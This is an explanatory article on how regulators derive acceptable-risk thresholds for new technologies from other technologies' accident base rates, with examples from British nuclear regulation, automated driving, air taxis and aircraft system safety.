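# Setting acceptable-risk thresholds for a new technology from the base rates of other technologies

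## What an acceptable-risk threshold is and why new technologies borrow one

An acceptable-risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which a regulator forbids a technology, or permits it only with further safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists nuclear, maritime, aviation and space regulators among those that use them. Once a technology has been in service for decades, its regulator can count the accidents and judge whether the record is good enough. A new technology has no record, but its regulator still has to set a threshold before it goes into service. Regulators usually borrow a number from whatever the technology replaces, from something similar, or from the background death rate.

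In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. Britain had not had enough reactor disasters to calculate a rate, so HSE looked at risks people already lived with. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a revision of a 1988 document, compares reactors with mining, road traffic, the industrial complex at Canvey Island on the Thames and a flood in central London, and bases its limits on the comparison.

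Engineers can estimate the risk of a new reactor from the failure rates of its parts, but they need a threshold to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues want the threshold set in advance, because companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Standard risk management follows the same order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts a process from international standards in which an organization sets its criteria during planning, before it identifies or analyzes any risk.

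Instead of borrowing a threshold, a regulator could weigh costs against benefits or require the best available equipment everywhere. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE objected that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best equipment ignores cost, so furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. A third approach draws standards from the risks of normal life, but these standards can tie decisions to worst cases that hardly resemble reality. HSE's own framework combines all three approaches.

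### Risk, rates and exposure

Engineers usually define risk as frequency times severity. By that measure, an accident that kills one person every 100 years and an accident that kills 100 people every 10,000 years both come to 0.01 deaths a year, though few people would treat them as equal. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, note that the product leaves out people's aversion to very severe events, their lack of control and the benefit they get in return. Combining injuries with deaths also requires choosing how to weight them. For German motorways, Junietz and colleagues assume that each step up in severity is ten times worse than the one below, and they concede that no standard weighting exists.

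A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure in a recorded group of cases. For commercial aviation, Junietz and colleagues give a rate of one fatal accident per ten million flights. The group of cases, here commercial flights, is called the reference class. Private flying would give a different rate, and choosing between such groups is known as the reference class problem. The unit of exposure, here one flight, is the denominator. Aviation statisticians prefer flights to kilometers because most accidents happen during take-off or landing.

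The unit used to measure risk can change the ranking of two technologies. At one fatal accident per ten million flights, a person who flies twice a year has a yearly chance of about 1 in 5 million of being on a flight that has a fatal accident, roughly a tenth of the risk of driving on a German motorway. For someone who flies twenty times a year, the chance is about 1 in 500,000, which is close to the motorway risk.

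Individual risk is the yearly chance that one exposed person dies from the technology. HSE dismisses a national average risk of one in twenty million from hang-gliding as meaningless, because nearly all the people it covers are not exposed to that risk. Societal risk is the expected harm to everyone together, including the chance of many deaths in one event. In 2001, HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years.

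### From a borrowed rate to a limit

The arithmetic that turns an old record into a new limit is short:

T = b × a / n

T is the threshold and b is the borrowed base rate. An adjustment factor a below 1 makes the limit stricter than the borrowed rate, and one above 1 makes it looser. The last term, n, is the number of systems or failures that share the limit. Since a and n have no units, T has the same unit as b.

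In an invented example, a driverless truck is to replace forklifts in warehouses. Over ten years, a country had 15,000 forklifts, each running 4,000 hours a year, and they killed 18 people who worked near them. The base rate b is therefore 18 deaths in 600 million hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per truck-hour. Because 18 is a small count, the true rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The regulator wants the new trucks to be three times as safe, partly because workers will have no driver to alert, so it sets a at one third. The overall limit is then 1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per truck-hour.

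Five failures could kill somebody: the truck fails to detect a person in its path, loses its brakes, loses its steering, drops its load or catches fire. Dividing the overall limit of 1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per truck-hour equally among them (n = 5) allows each failure 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the regulator had allowed each failure the full 1 × 10⁻⁸, the five together could have reached 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is worse than the forklifts' rate. The split is equal only for convenience. A sixth failure that nobody thought of has no share, and it can push the total over the limit even if the other five stay within their shares.

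The limit per truck-hour has to be converted into a yearly risk for each worker. At the overall limit, a truck running 4,000 hours a year causes 4 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year. If eight people work around each truck and are equally exposed, the individual risk is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per person-year, or 1 in 200,000. If twice as many trucks work among the same eight people, their risk doubles, even though every truck still meets its limit. The national death toll also rises with the number of trucks. A fleet of 15,000 trucks at the limit would cause 0.6 deaths a year, compared with 1.8 for the forklifts, but if the new trucks are cheap and the fleet grows to 150,000, it would cause 6 a year.

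Junietz and colleagues convert a per-kilometer risk limit for automated driving on motorways into an annual one. They multiply 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per kilometer by an assumed average of 4,000 km a year and get 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person-year. A commuter who drives 40,000 km a year would face ten times that risk.

Determining n can be harder than it seems. In 1988 HSE judged that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole program of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. If the program had 20 reactors, each would be allowed one such accident in 200,000 years. By 1992 HSE had dropped the program-wide limit and proposed to limit the risk of a major event at each plant instead, because nobody knew how many reactors there would be or what risks future designs would carry, and decisions to build were made one at a time. A limit per plant solved that practical problem, but it lets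 the total risk grow with the number of plants.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk that meets a limit may still have to be reduced. British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which has traditionally meant until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE, the regulator, applies this duty between two limits. It refuses an activity in all but exceptional cases if the annual risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public. It does not usually press for further reduction if the risk is below 1 in a million a year.

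Both thresholds are borrowed from existing risks. According to HSE, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, though fishermen, divers and a few other groups faced higher risks. The limit for the public is a tenth of that and happened to equal the average risk of dying in traffic. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home.

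The hypothetical warehouse worker's risk, 1 in 200,000, falls between the limits. If a better sensor halved that risk, it would prevent 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per truck each year. At the £1 million per prevented death that HSE used in 2001, the benefit would be worth £20 per truck each year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending no more than that. ALARP requires the employer to spend more if necessary, but people disagree about how much more.

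The upper limits "rarely bite", in HSE's words. Even construction, a dangerous trade, had a fatality rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. Most of the pressure to improve therefore comes from ALARP, which is now under revision in both Britain and the United States. In November 2025, a British taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing the test of gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, links the proposal to a court's remark that the older test was an "unjustified gloss on statutory wording". According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government's reply includes a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and an expert panel on tolerability due to report by June 2026. *Government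 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further, proposing to keep the maximum radiation doses as they are but replace the American version of the principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", with a "graded approach" of set actions (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). The health physicist Emily Caffrey complained of the old rule that "reasonable" is ambiguous and that in practice companies had to adopt ever stricter protection (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). The complaint is fair, but a duty to do better than the limit keeps the harm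 modest when the limit is somewhat too loose. Weakening that duty makes safety depend more on having borrowed the right number.

### Limits on something other than risk

Often nobody can estimate the risk that a threshold is meant to limit, so the regulator limits a measurable proxy instead. For hazardous substances at work, HSE limited the concentration in the air, averaged over eight hours or fifteen minutes, and called dose a "necessary surrogate for risk". For most substances, there was too little data to connect a concentration with a probability of disease, though HSE named chrysotile asbestos as an exception. Where a substance caused cancer and had no identifiable safe level, the maximum was the concentration that the workplaces with the hardest control problem could reasonably achieve, so it did not correspond to any stated risk.

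Radiation is a better case because a dose limit can be converted into a risk limit and back. In 1992, HSE estimated that a yearly dose of 1 millisievert carried a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000 a year, and 5 millisieverts about 1 in 4,000. The conversion can change, though. Radiation experts had recently raised their estimate of the harm per unit of dose, so the same dose limit now corresponded to a higher estimated risk.

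Test scores are proxies too. A driving examiner infers a learner's crash risk from a few maneuvers. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities easier to evaluate than risk but an imperfect guide to it, because harm also depends on who uses a system and how well society has prepared. The formula above gives a limit on risk. Converting that into a limit on a dose, a score or a capability requires an estimate of how the measure relates to risk, and the resulting limit can be no more reliable than that estimate.

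### Acceptable and accepted

HSE calls a risk tolerable if people live with it for the sake of a benefit and expect others to control it, and acceptable if they take it "pretty well as it is". Much of the literature uses "acceptable" for both. Neither word describes what the public will put up with. Junietz and colleagues point out that the public could reject an automated car that met every limit they derive if, by bad luck, a fatal crash happened in the first days of service.

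People can also want stricter controls on an old and familiar activity than its base rate of death would suggest. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licensing for commercial adventure centers, a form of control it normally kept for things like explosives and nuclear plants. The consultation document noted that the historic risk of death was low, but HSE records that the public wanted the controls.

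### The order of the work

Setting a threshold from another technology's record involves six tasks, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Choose the comparison, which fixes b. In the warehouse case it was forklifts, but it could have been all factory machinery, or the risk of death at work in general.
2. Choose the exposure unit. The regulator needs one in which the old records exist and the new technology can also produce a count.
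3. Adjust. HSE's limit for the public is its limit for workers with a at one tenth, on the ground that the public should bear much less.
4. Apportion the limit among everything that shares it. The well-known aircraft figure of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours comes out of this step.
5. Verify that the new technology complies. At the overall limit in the warehouse example, the regulator should expect one death in 100 million truck-hours, so a trial with 100 trucks would run for 250 years before the first death was due. Evidence of some other kind has to fill the gap.
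6. Revise. Junietz and colleagues took figures for accepted risk that date mostly from the 1970s and 1980s and cut them to a quarter, in line with the fall in the death rate since. On their reasoning, a regulator who copied the old figures unchanged would allow four times too much.

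## Choosing what to compare the new technology with

A regulator first has to choose where to take its base rate from. It can use the record of what the new technology replaces, the record of a similar technology, the background death rate, or the risks that people already tolerate elsewhere in their lives.

Comparing a new technology with the one it replaces comes closest to telling the public whether the switch will make people safer. European railway standards include such a rule, known by its French initials as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the comparable system already in service. The American engineer Chauncey Starr applied the same idea to nuclear power in 1969. He estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that figure as a criterion for reactors. But the new technology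 may add to the old one instead of replacing it, and if the old technology has a poor safety record, a limit based on that record will be lax.

A similar technology makes a useful comparison because engineers know how it fails, and its regulator already has inspectors, reporting rules and years of accident counts. But similarity depends on which features are compared. An electric air taxi resembles a helicopter in how it takes off, an airliner in how its seats are sold, and a car in the trips people would use it for.

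The background death rate is available even when no existing technology resembles the new one, since most countries publish deaths by age and sex. Railway engineers use it in the minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) rule, which limits the risk of death from a technical system to a small share of the lowest natural death rate of any age group. However, the background rate measures how often people die, not what risk they have accepted in exchange for a benefit. It also falls as medicine improves, which tightens the limit for reasons unrelated to the technology.

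Risks that people already tolerate at least come with benefits, but there are many to choose from. HSE's lower limit, one in a million a year, roughly matches the risk of electrocution at home. Junietz and colleagues cite an engineering consultancy, Risk & Reliability Associates, that made the same boundary ten times stricter by matching it to the chance of being struck by lightning, about one in ten million.

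### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. These statistics could both be true, yet a doctor deciding whether to send an English patient with consumption to Madeira would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one the doctor used.

The reference class problem arises because every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the statistics alone do not determine which rate applies. Philosophers long treated it as a problem only for frequentism, which defines probability as the rate of an event within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories face versions of it, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, unless they are too uninformative to guide a decision.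 His remedy is to treat all probability as conditional. On this view, an air taxi has a risk only given that it is classed as, say, an aircraft or a form of city transport. This removes the question of which rate is the true one but, as Hájek acknowledges, leaves open which rate to act on.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic advice is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. "Aviation" is too wide. Hoxie (1985), in *Transportation Fatalities*, found that most US aviation deaths between 1975 and 1983 occurred in general aviation, which covers private and other flying outside the airlines and the military. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Committee on Aviation and Hazardous Sports* (1976) used a still narrower class, pleasure flying. But narrower classes have fewer accidents to count, and two equally narrow classes can still give different rates, as they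 do for Venn's Englishman. The advice fails for a new technology because the narrowest class is the technology itself, which has no cases.

A regulator therefore has to justify its choice of comparison class by what the threshold is for, because it cannot look up the right one.

### Starr's thousandfold gap

In his 1969 paper in *Science*, Starr assumed that society had arrived, by trial and error, at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of the technologies it uses. If so, accident records show which risks people find acceptable. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this method of inferring what people want from what they do.

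He counted risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure and expressed benefit in dollars. He compared American miners' wages with their accident rates, and plotted voluntary and involuntary activities on a graph of risk against benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, summarize three results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable. People also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

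If Starr's thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks were reliable, a regulator could set a threshold by taking the base rate of any familiar activity and multiplying or dividing it by a thousand, depending on whether exposure to the new technology is voluntary.

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found that no single number describes the gap between voluntary and involuntary risk. Starr's involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had no benefit figure for natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. With it removed, the best fit to the other three had risk rising with roughly the sixth power of benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for the voluntary data. Two curves with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured.

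The curve had only three points, so moving one could also change its shape. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much of the economy would vanish without it. Otway and Cohen showed that the whole utility sector's sales came to only about $100 per person. They did not insist that their figure was right, but using it would shift that point tenfold. Separately, when they subtracted $2 an hour from miners' wages as pay for the work itself, the remaining "risk pay" rose roughly in line with risk, and the cubic relationship disappeared.

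The disease benchmark came from charts in which more people took up driving or flying as the risk fell, until the risk leveled off near the death rate from disease. Otway and Cohen pointed to income as a more ordinary explanation for the growth in driving. While participation grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold, and more people could afford a car.

Otway and Cohen rejected Starr's number, but they accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk play an important part in whether people take it. They also complained that people who cited Starr often omitted the many caveats he had attached to his results.

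### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues tested Starr's assumption by directly questioning 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the procedure in detail because they repeated it almost unchanged.

Each person considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. One group judged only the benefits to society and the other only the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then said whether each current risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one at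 which more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Finally, everyone rated each item on nine seven-point scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well the people exposed know it, how well scientists know it, how far people can avoid it through skill, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

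The answers went against Starr's premise that society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit. Respondents considered most current risks too high, and they saw little systematic relation between an activity's current risk and its benefit. The relation appeared only after they had adjusted the risks to the levels they would accept. People do tolerate more risk for more benefit, but existing accident rates are a poor guide to how much risk they will accept.

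Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review of this research from the early 1980s, report that what people would accept depended not only on voluntariness but also on familiarity, control, potential for catastrophe, fairness and the state of knowledge. Respondents tended to rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well known too, so a large gap between skiing and food preservatives might reflect control or familiarity as much as choice. Starr's data could not separate these effects. Statistical analysis reduced the nine scales to two underlying factors, how much dread a hazard arouses and how poorly people understand it. Dread better predicted how far people wanted a risk reduced and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

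In *Rating the Risks*, the same research group asked students, members of a business and civic club, and experts in risk assessment to rate the 30 items. The experts' ratings tracked annual deaths so closely that the experts seemed to mean little else by risk. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous item, while the club members ranked it eighth. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. The leading official study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

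A threshold based on what the public says it will accept would depend on such estimates, whether or not they are correct. Respondents can also ask for more safety on a questionnaire without giving anything up for it, and the samples were small and far from representative. Still, when Fox-Glassman and Weber put the questions to 83 Americans online in 2013, the ranking of perceived risks had hardly changed. Dread had become more influential, and lack of choice and lack of control now contributed more to dread. Starr was therefore right that choice matters, but neither he nor his critics found a fixed multiplier that a regulator could use.

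Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued more generally that people accept options, and that risk is only one feature of an option. A person who drives to work accepts the risk of a crash along with the car, the job and the lack of a bus. Using the death rate from driving as the threshold for a new technology assumes that this person has also agreed to the same risk under different conditions, which they haven't.

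### Fritzsche's levels

Engineers needed numbers all the same. A. F. Fritzsche's 1986 book *Wie sicher leben wir?* (How safely do we live?) sorted accepted risks by the kind of exposure, and Junietz and colleagues use the levels as a starting point for automated driving. They are individual risks:

| Kind of exposure | Accepted risk per person-year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary, such as climbing or motorcycling | No clear limit; typically up to 1 in 100 |
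| Occupational | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Involuntary, such as a train or airplane crash | About 1 in 1 million |
| Major technology, such as chemical or nuclear plants | About 1 in 10 million |

The ladder is easier to defend than a single ratio because it separates workers from bystanders and has a separate rung for large industrial plants. However, it doesn't independently support Starr's findings, because Fritzsche drew partly on Starr's work. Its steps are also whole powers of ten, so it can show a regulator little more than the right order of magnitude.

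Fritzsche's levels describe the risk people accept, and a regulator's upper limit may be far higher. HSE's limit for workers, for example, is a hundred times Fritzsche's occupational level. Anyone who borrows a figure for "the accepted risk at work" needs to know whether it is a level people accept or a regulator's upper limit.

It can be hard to say how voluntarily a person takes a risk. Fritzsche counts a death in an airplane crash as involuntary, although the passenger chose to buy a ticket. Junietz and colleagues reason that people who buy and switch on an automated driving system do so voluntarily, but they hold the system to the occupational level, which is much stricter than the voluntary one. They use the involuntary level for other people on the road, who gain little from the automated car.

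### An electric air taxi

An electric air taxi is a small aircraft that takes off and lands vertically on battery-powered rotors and carries a few passengers across a city. Cars, light aircraft and airliners are plausible comparisons, and each has a safety record that can be expressed as fatal accidents per hour of use.

For cars, the figures in Junietz and colleagues imply about 1.5 fatal accidents per billion kilometers on German motorways, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 100 km/h. The airliner rate of one fatal accident per ten million flights is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if the average flight lasts two hours. For small airplanes, US National Transportation Safety Board statistics show roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours of general aviation in recent years, or 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This figure is only approximate because general aviation also includes business jets and helicopters.

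Suppose that the regulator adopts each rate unchanged, and that a country has 1,000 air taxis, each flying 1,500 hours a year:

| Comparison | Limit per flight hour | Fatal accidents allowed in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 a year |
| Cars on German motorways | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | One every 4 to 5 years |
| Airliners | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | One every 13 years |

The loosest limit is 200 times the strictest. A commuter who takes 100 15-minute flights a year spends 25 hours in the air. At the light-aircraft rate, the commuter's yearly chance of being in a fatal accident would be 1 in 4,000, which is higher than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. At the airliner rate, it would be 1 in 800,000, close to Fritzsche's level for involuntary risk.

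The choice within each class also matters. Motorways are among the safest roads, but an air taxi would mostly replace city trips. *A Comparison of Risk*, an official US compilation, gives about 1.3 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on all roads for 1999 to 2003. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than twice the motorway figure.

Changing the unit can change which technology gives the stricter limit. An air taxi on 15-minute hops would make four flights an hour, so if the regulator required it to be as safe per flight as an airliner, the limit would be 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, looser than the limit based on motorways. If the regulator required the same safety per kilometer, with the air taxi flying at 200 km/h and the airliner at 800 km/h, the limit would be 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A regulator could therefore use the airliner record alone to justify limits that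 differ by a factor of 32.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose airliners as the comparison for air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) reports that EASA planned to hold these air taxis to the large-airplane figure of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. The wording of the category suggests that EASA chose this figure because the passengers cannot influence the outcome and the people underneath never agreed to the flight.

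That figure applies to one failure condition at a time and leaves out accidents with other causes, such as pilot error, so it can't be compared directly with the limits in the table. If there are 100 such conditions, as assumed in airliner rules, the total for technical failures would be 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, between the motorway and airliner rows.

EASA was arguably too strict. Junietz and colleagues describe Airbus data on four generations of airliner, in which each generation began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already flying and took five to ten years to become the safest. An air taxi that had to match the mature airliner record on its first day would be held to a standard that new airliners did not meet. But airliners had passengers who were already used to flying and airports away from the densest streets, and an air taxi service would have neither at the start.

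### Tests of a good comparison

The reference class for a new technology should consist of technologies that do the same job, because those are what people would otherwise use. An air taxi that carries people across a city should therefore be compared with cars rather than airliners, which nobody takes for such trips. Light aircraft are only a partial match because many of their flights are for pleasure or training.

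The comparison technology should also put the same kinds of people at risk. A car mostly endangers people on the road, who are often drivers and benefit from driving. An air taxi also endangers people in their homes and offices. When no single comparison class covers everyone at risk, a regulator can set one limit for users and another for bystanders, as Junietz and colleagues do, and require the technology to meet both.

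People's control over the risk also matters to the comparison. A private pilot can cancel a flight in bad weather and a driver can slow down, but an air taxi passenger can do neither. This is the best argument for using the airliner record as the comparison and the most serious objection to using the light-aircraft record. The surveys support giving control this much weight, though they give no exact factor for it.

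The worst case needs a separate look because an average rate can hide it. A car crash usually kills one or two people, whereas an air taxi could come down on a crowd, and a software fault shared by a whole fleet could cause several crashes before anybody grounded the fleet. Even the possible death toll may understate the consequences. Slovic and colleagues point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, which killed nobody at the time and was expected to cause few if any later cancers, yet transformed the American nuclear industry. They suggest that an accident does more damage when people take it as a warning of worse to come. People would take the first crash of a new kind of aircraft as such a warning.

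Finally, the reliability of a comparison depends on the records of accidents and use. Airlines have to report accidents and critical incidents, and their flights are easy to count. German police attend even minor motorway accidents because the accidents block traffic, but statisticians have to estimate the distance driven from traffic density. Fatal crashes of American light aircraft are well documented, but the hours flown come from a survey of owners. Some familiar hazards have no usable record. *Rating the Risks* found estimates of annual deaths for only 25 of its 30 activities, and food coloring was among the five without one.

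## Dividing a historical accident rate among failures: aircraft systems

Since the 1960s, aviation regulators have used the accident record of existing airliners to set limits on how often failures may occur in new ones. Their best-known limit is one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The limit grew out of work on Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no accident record of its own.

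### From one in a million to one in a billion

The derivation appears in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular in which the US Federal Aviation Administration explains how manufacturers can comply with its rule on aircraft systems. Engineers know the circular by its number, AC 25.1309. British regulators reached the limit in four steps:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight hours.
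2. They estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of those accidents, which gave all systems together an allowance of one in ten million hours.
3. They assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
4. They divided the allowance equally, so that each condition received one in a billion hours, or 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

In the formula T = b × a / n, b is 1 × 10⁻⁶. The regulators divided first by ten and then by a hundred, so n is 1,000. The adjustment factor a is 1 because they asked only that systems in new aircraft cause no more accidents than those in old ones.

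The last two steps were a shortcut. Concorde's standard limited only the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions. During certification, the regulators found it onerous and somewhat impractical to analyze every hazard to check that total, so they gave each condition a fixed share of it, which engineers could check one condition at a time.

Only the first input resembles a measurement, and the regulators gave it only to the nearest power of ten. As a rough check, the mid-1960s *Time* essay *Safety in the Air* gives one airline accident per 800,000 flight hours in 1965, close to the regulators' figure, but one per 85,000 hours in 1959. The essay does not define an accident, so the agreement with the 1965 rate may be partly luck. If the regulators had started from the 1959 rate, the same division would have produced a limit about twelve times looser.

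The 10 percent was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. The assumed count matters most because it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten:

| Catastrophic failure conditions | Limit for each that keeps the total at 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | Total if each one is at 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

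With 1,000 conditions at the limit, systems alone would cause as many accidents as all causes together did when the regulators began. In practice, many conditions fall well below the limit, which lowers the total. But the count also depends on how finely engineers divide the hazards. If they split one condition into ten, each gets the full allowance.

### How manufacturers use the number

The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) introduced the number into American guidance. A rule from 1970 already required the worst failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", and the circular interpreted this as a probability on the order of 1 × 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, without explaining where the figure came from. Railway engineers use the same figure, and people now cite it in debates about AI.

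Under current guidance, the limit on how often a failure condition may occur loosens a hundredfold with each step down in severity class. A "hazardous" condition, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, may occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. For a "major" condition, which adds significantly to the crew's workload or reduces safety margins, the limit is about once in 100,000 flight hours.

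Nobody can fly a new aircraft long enough to observe a rate of one in a billion, so engineers calculate it by combining the failure rates of parts. In the 2024 circular's worked example, one part fails once in ten million hours, so it has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of failing on a 2.5-hour flight. A backup fails four times in a million hours, but nobody notices until an inspection, and inspections are 1,000 hours apart. The chance that the backup has already failed can therefore reach 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives a 1 × 10⁻⁹ chance that both parts have failed by the end of the flight.

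The FAA would still reject this design because a separate rule allows the hidden fault to be present no more than one time in a thousand. Inspecting the backup every 250 hours would satisfy that rule. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A fire, a burst tire or a maintenance error could disable both parts at once, so the FAA asks for a separate analysis of common causes.

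Two further rules keep manufacturers from relying on the calculated probability alone. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough to comply. The FAA also warns that its probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

### The earlier target for automatic landing

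British engineers set numerical limits on failure for automatic landing before Concorde. Fog regularly closed London's airports, and from the late 1940s a government research group, the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, developed a system that could land an aircraft without the pilot's help. *The development of Automatic Landing*, an account by a former member of the unit, dates the first demonstration of the whole system to July 1950. The early versions had a single channel, so one equipment fault could cause a crash.

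Before airlines could use the system with passengers aboard, the unit, the regulators and the two British state airlines had to decide how often it could be allowed to fail. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, they wrote the safety requirements as maximum tolerable failure rates. The Air Registration Board, which then set British airworthiness standards, issued a working document in 1961. *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) cites a 1960 paper for one of the Board's committees on how reliable the equipment had to be. The target usually associated with this period is one in ten million.

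The Board may have taken that target from the accident record of manual landings, a natural source since the new system replaced them, but this is not established. The former member's account describes the failure rates but not their source. Time described automatic landing as a way to eliminate the cause of more than half of all fatal crashes. Accidents were therefore certainly part of the motive for building the system, but that motive did not determine how often it could be allowed to fail.

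The method was still unsettled several years later. Osder (1967), in *Avionics Requirements for All Weather Landing of Advanced SST's*, a report for NASA, called safety and reliability the essential guidelines for this work but wrote that "a clear concept of how to evaluate these factors is lacking". Osder also noticed that safety and reliability could conflict, because a monitor that catches failures makes a system safer but adds another part that can fail. Some monitors were more complex than the equipment they monitored.

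Trials could not demonstrate a rate of one in ten million either. In December 1962 the aviation minister told Parliament, according to Hansard (1962), that the system had made over 10,000 safe landings, which was far too few. The engineers relied on redundancy instead. The Trident airliner had three separate channels, so that if one disagreed with the other two, the system could disconnect it.

Automatic landing also affected how regulators count exposure. The FAA's 1982 circular normally expresses risk per flight hour, but for a function used only at one point in a flight, it calls for the risk per use, such as per landing. A manufacturer seeking approval for equipment meant for landing in fog also could not claim credit for the rarity of fog. If one landing in a hundred took place in fog, that credit would have allowed the equipment to fail a hundred times as often when pilots needed it.

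### The Boeing 787 batteries

When a system fails more often than it should, the limit may have been too loose, the engineers may have underestimated the failure rate, or they may have put the failure in the wrong severity class and so applied the wrong limit.

The Boeing 787 entered service in October 2011 with lithium-ion batteries in a role that was new for large airliners. Boeing calculated that a battery would vent smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 vented smoke in flight over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Regulators grounded the fleet, which had flown fewer than 100,000 hours.

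At Boeing's predicted rate, 100,000 hours should have produced at most 0.01 such events, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 20,000. The observed rate was at least 200 times the prediction. Two events are too few to determine the true rate precisely, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

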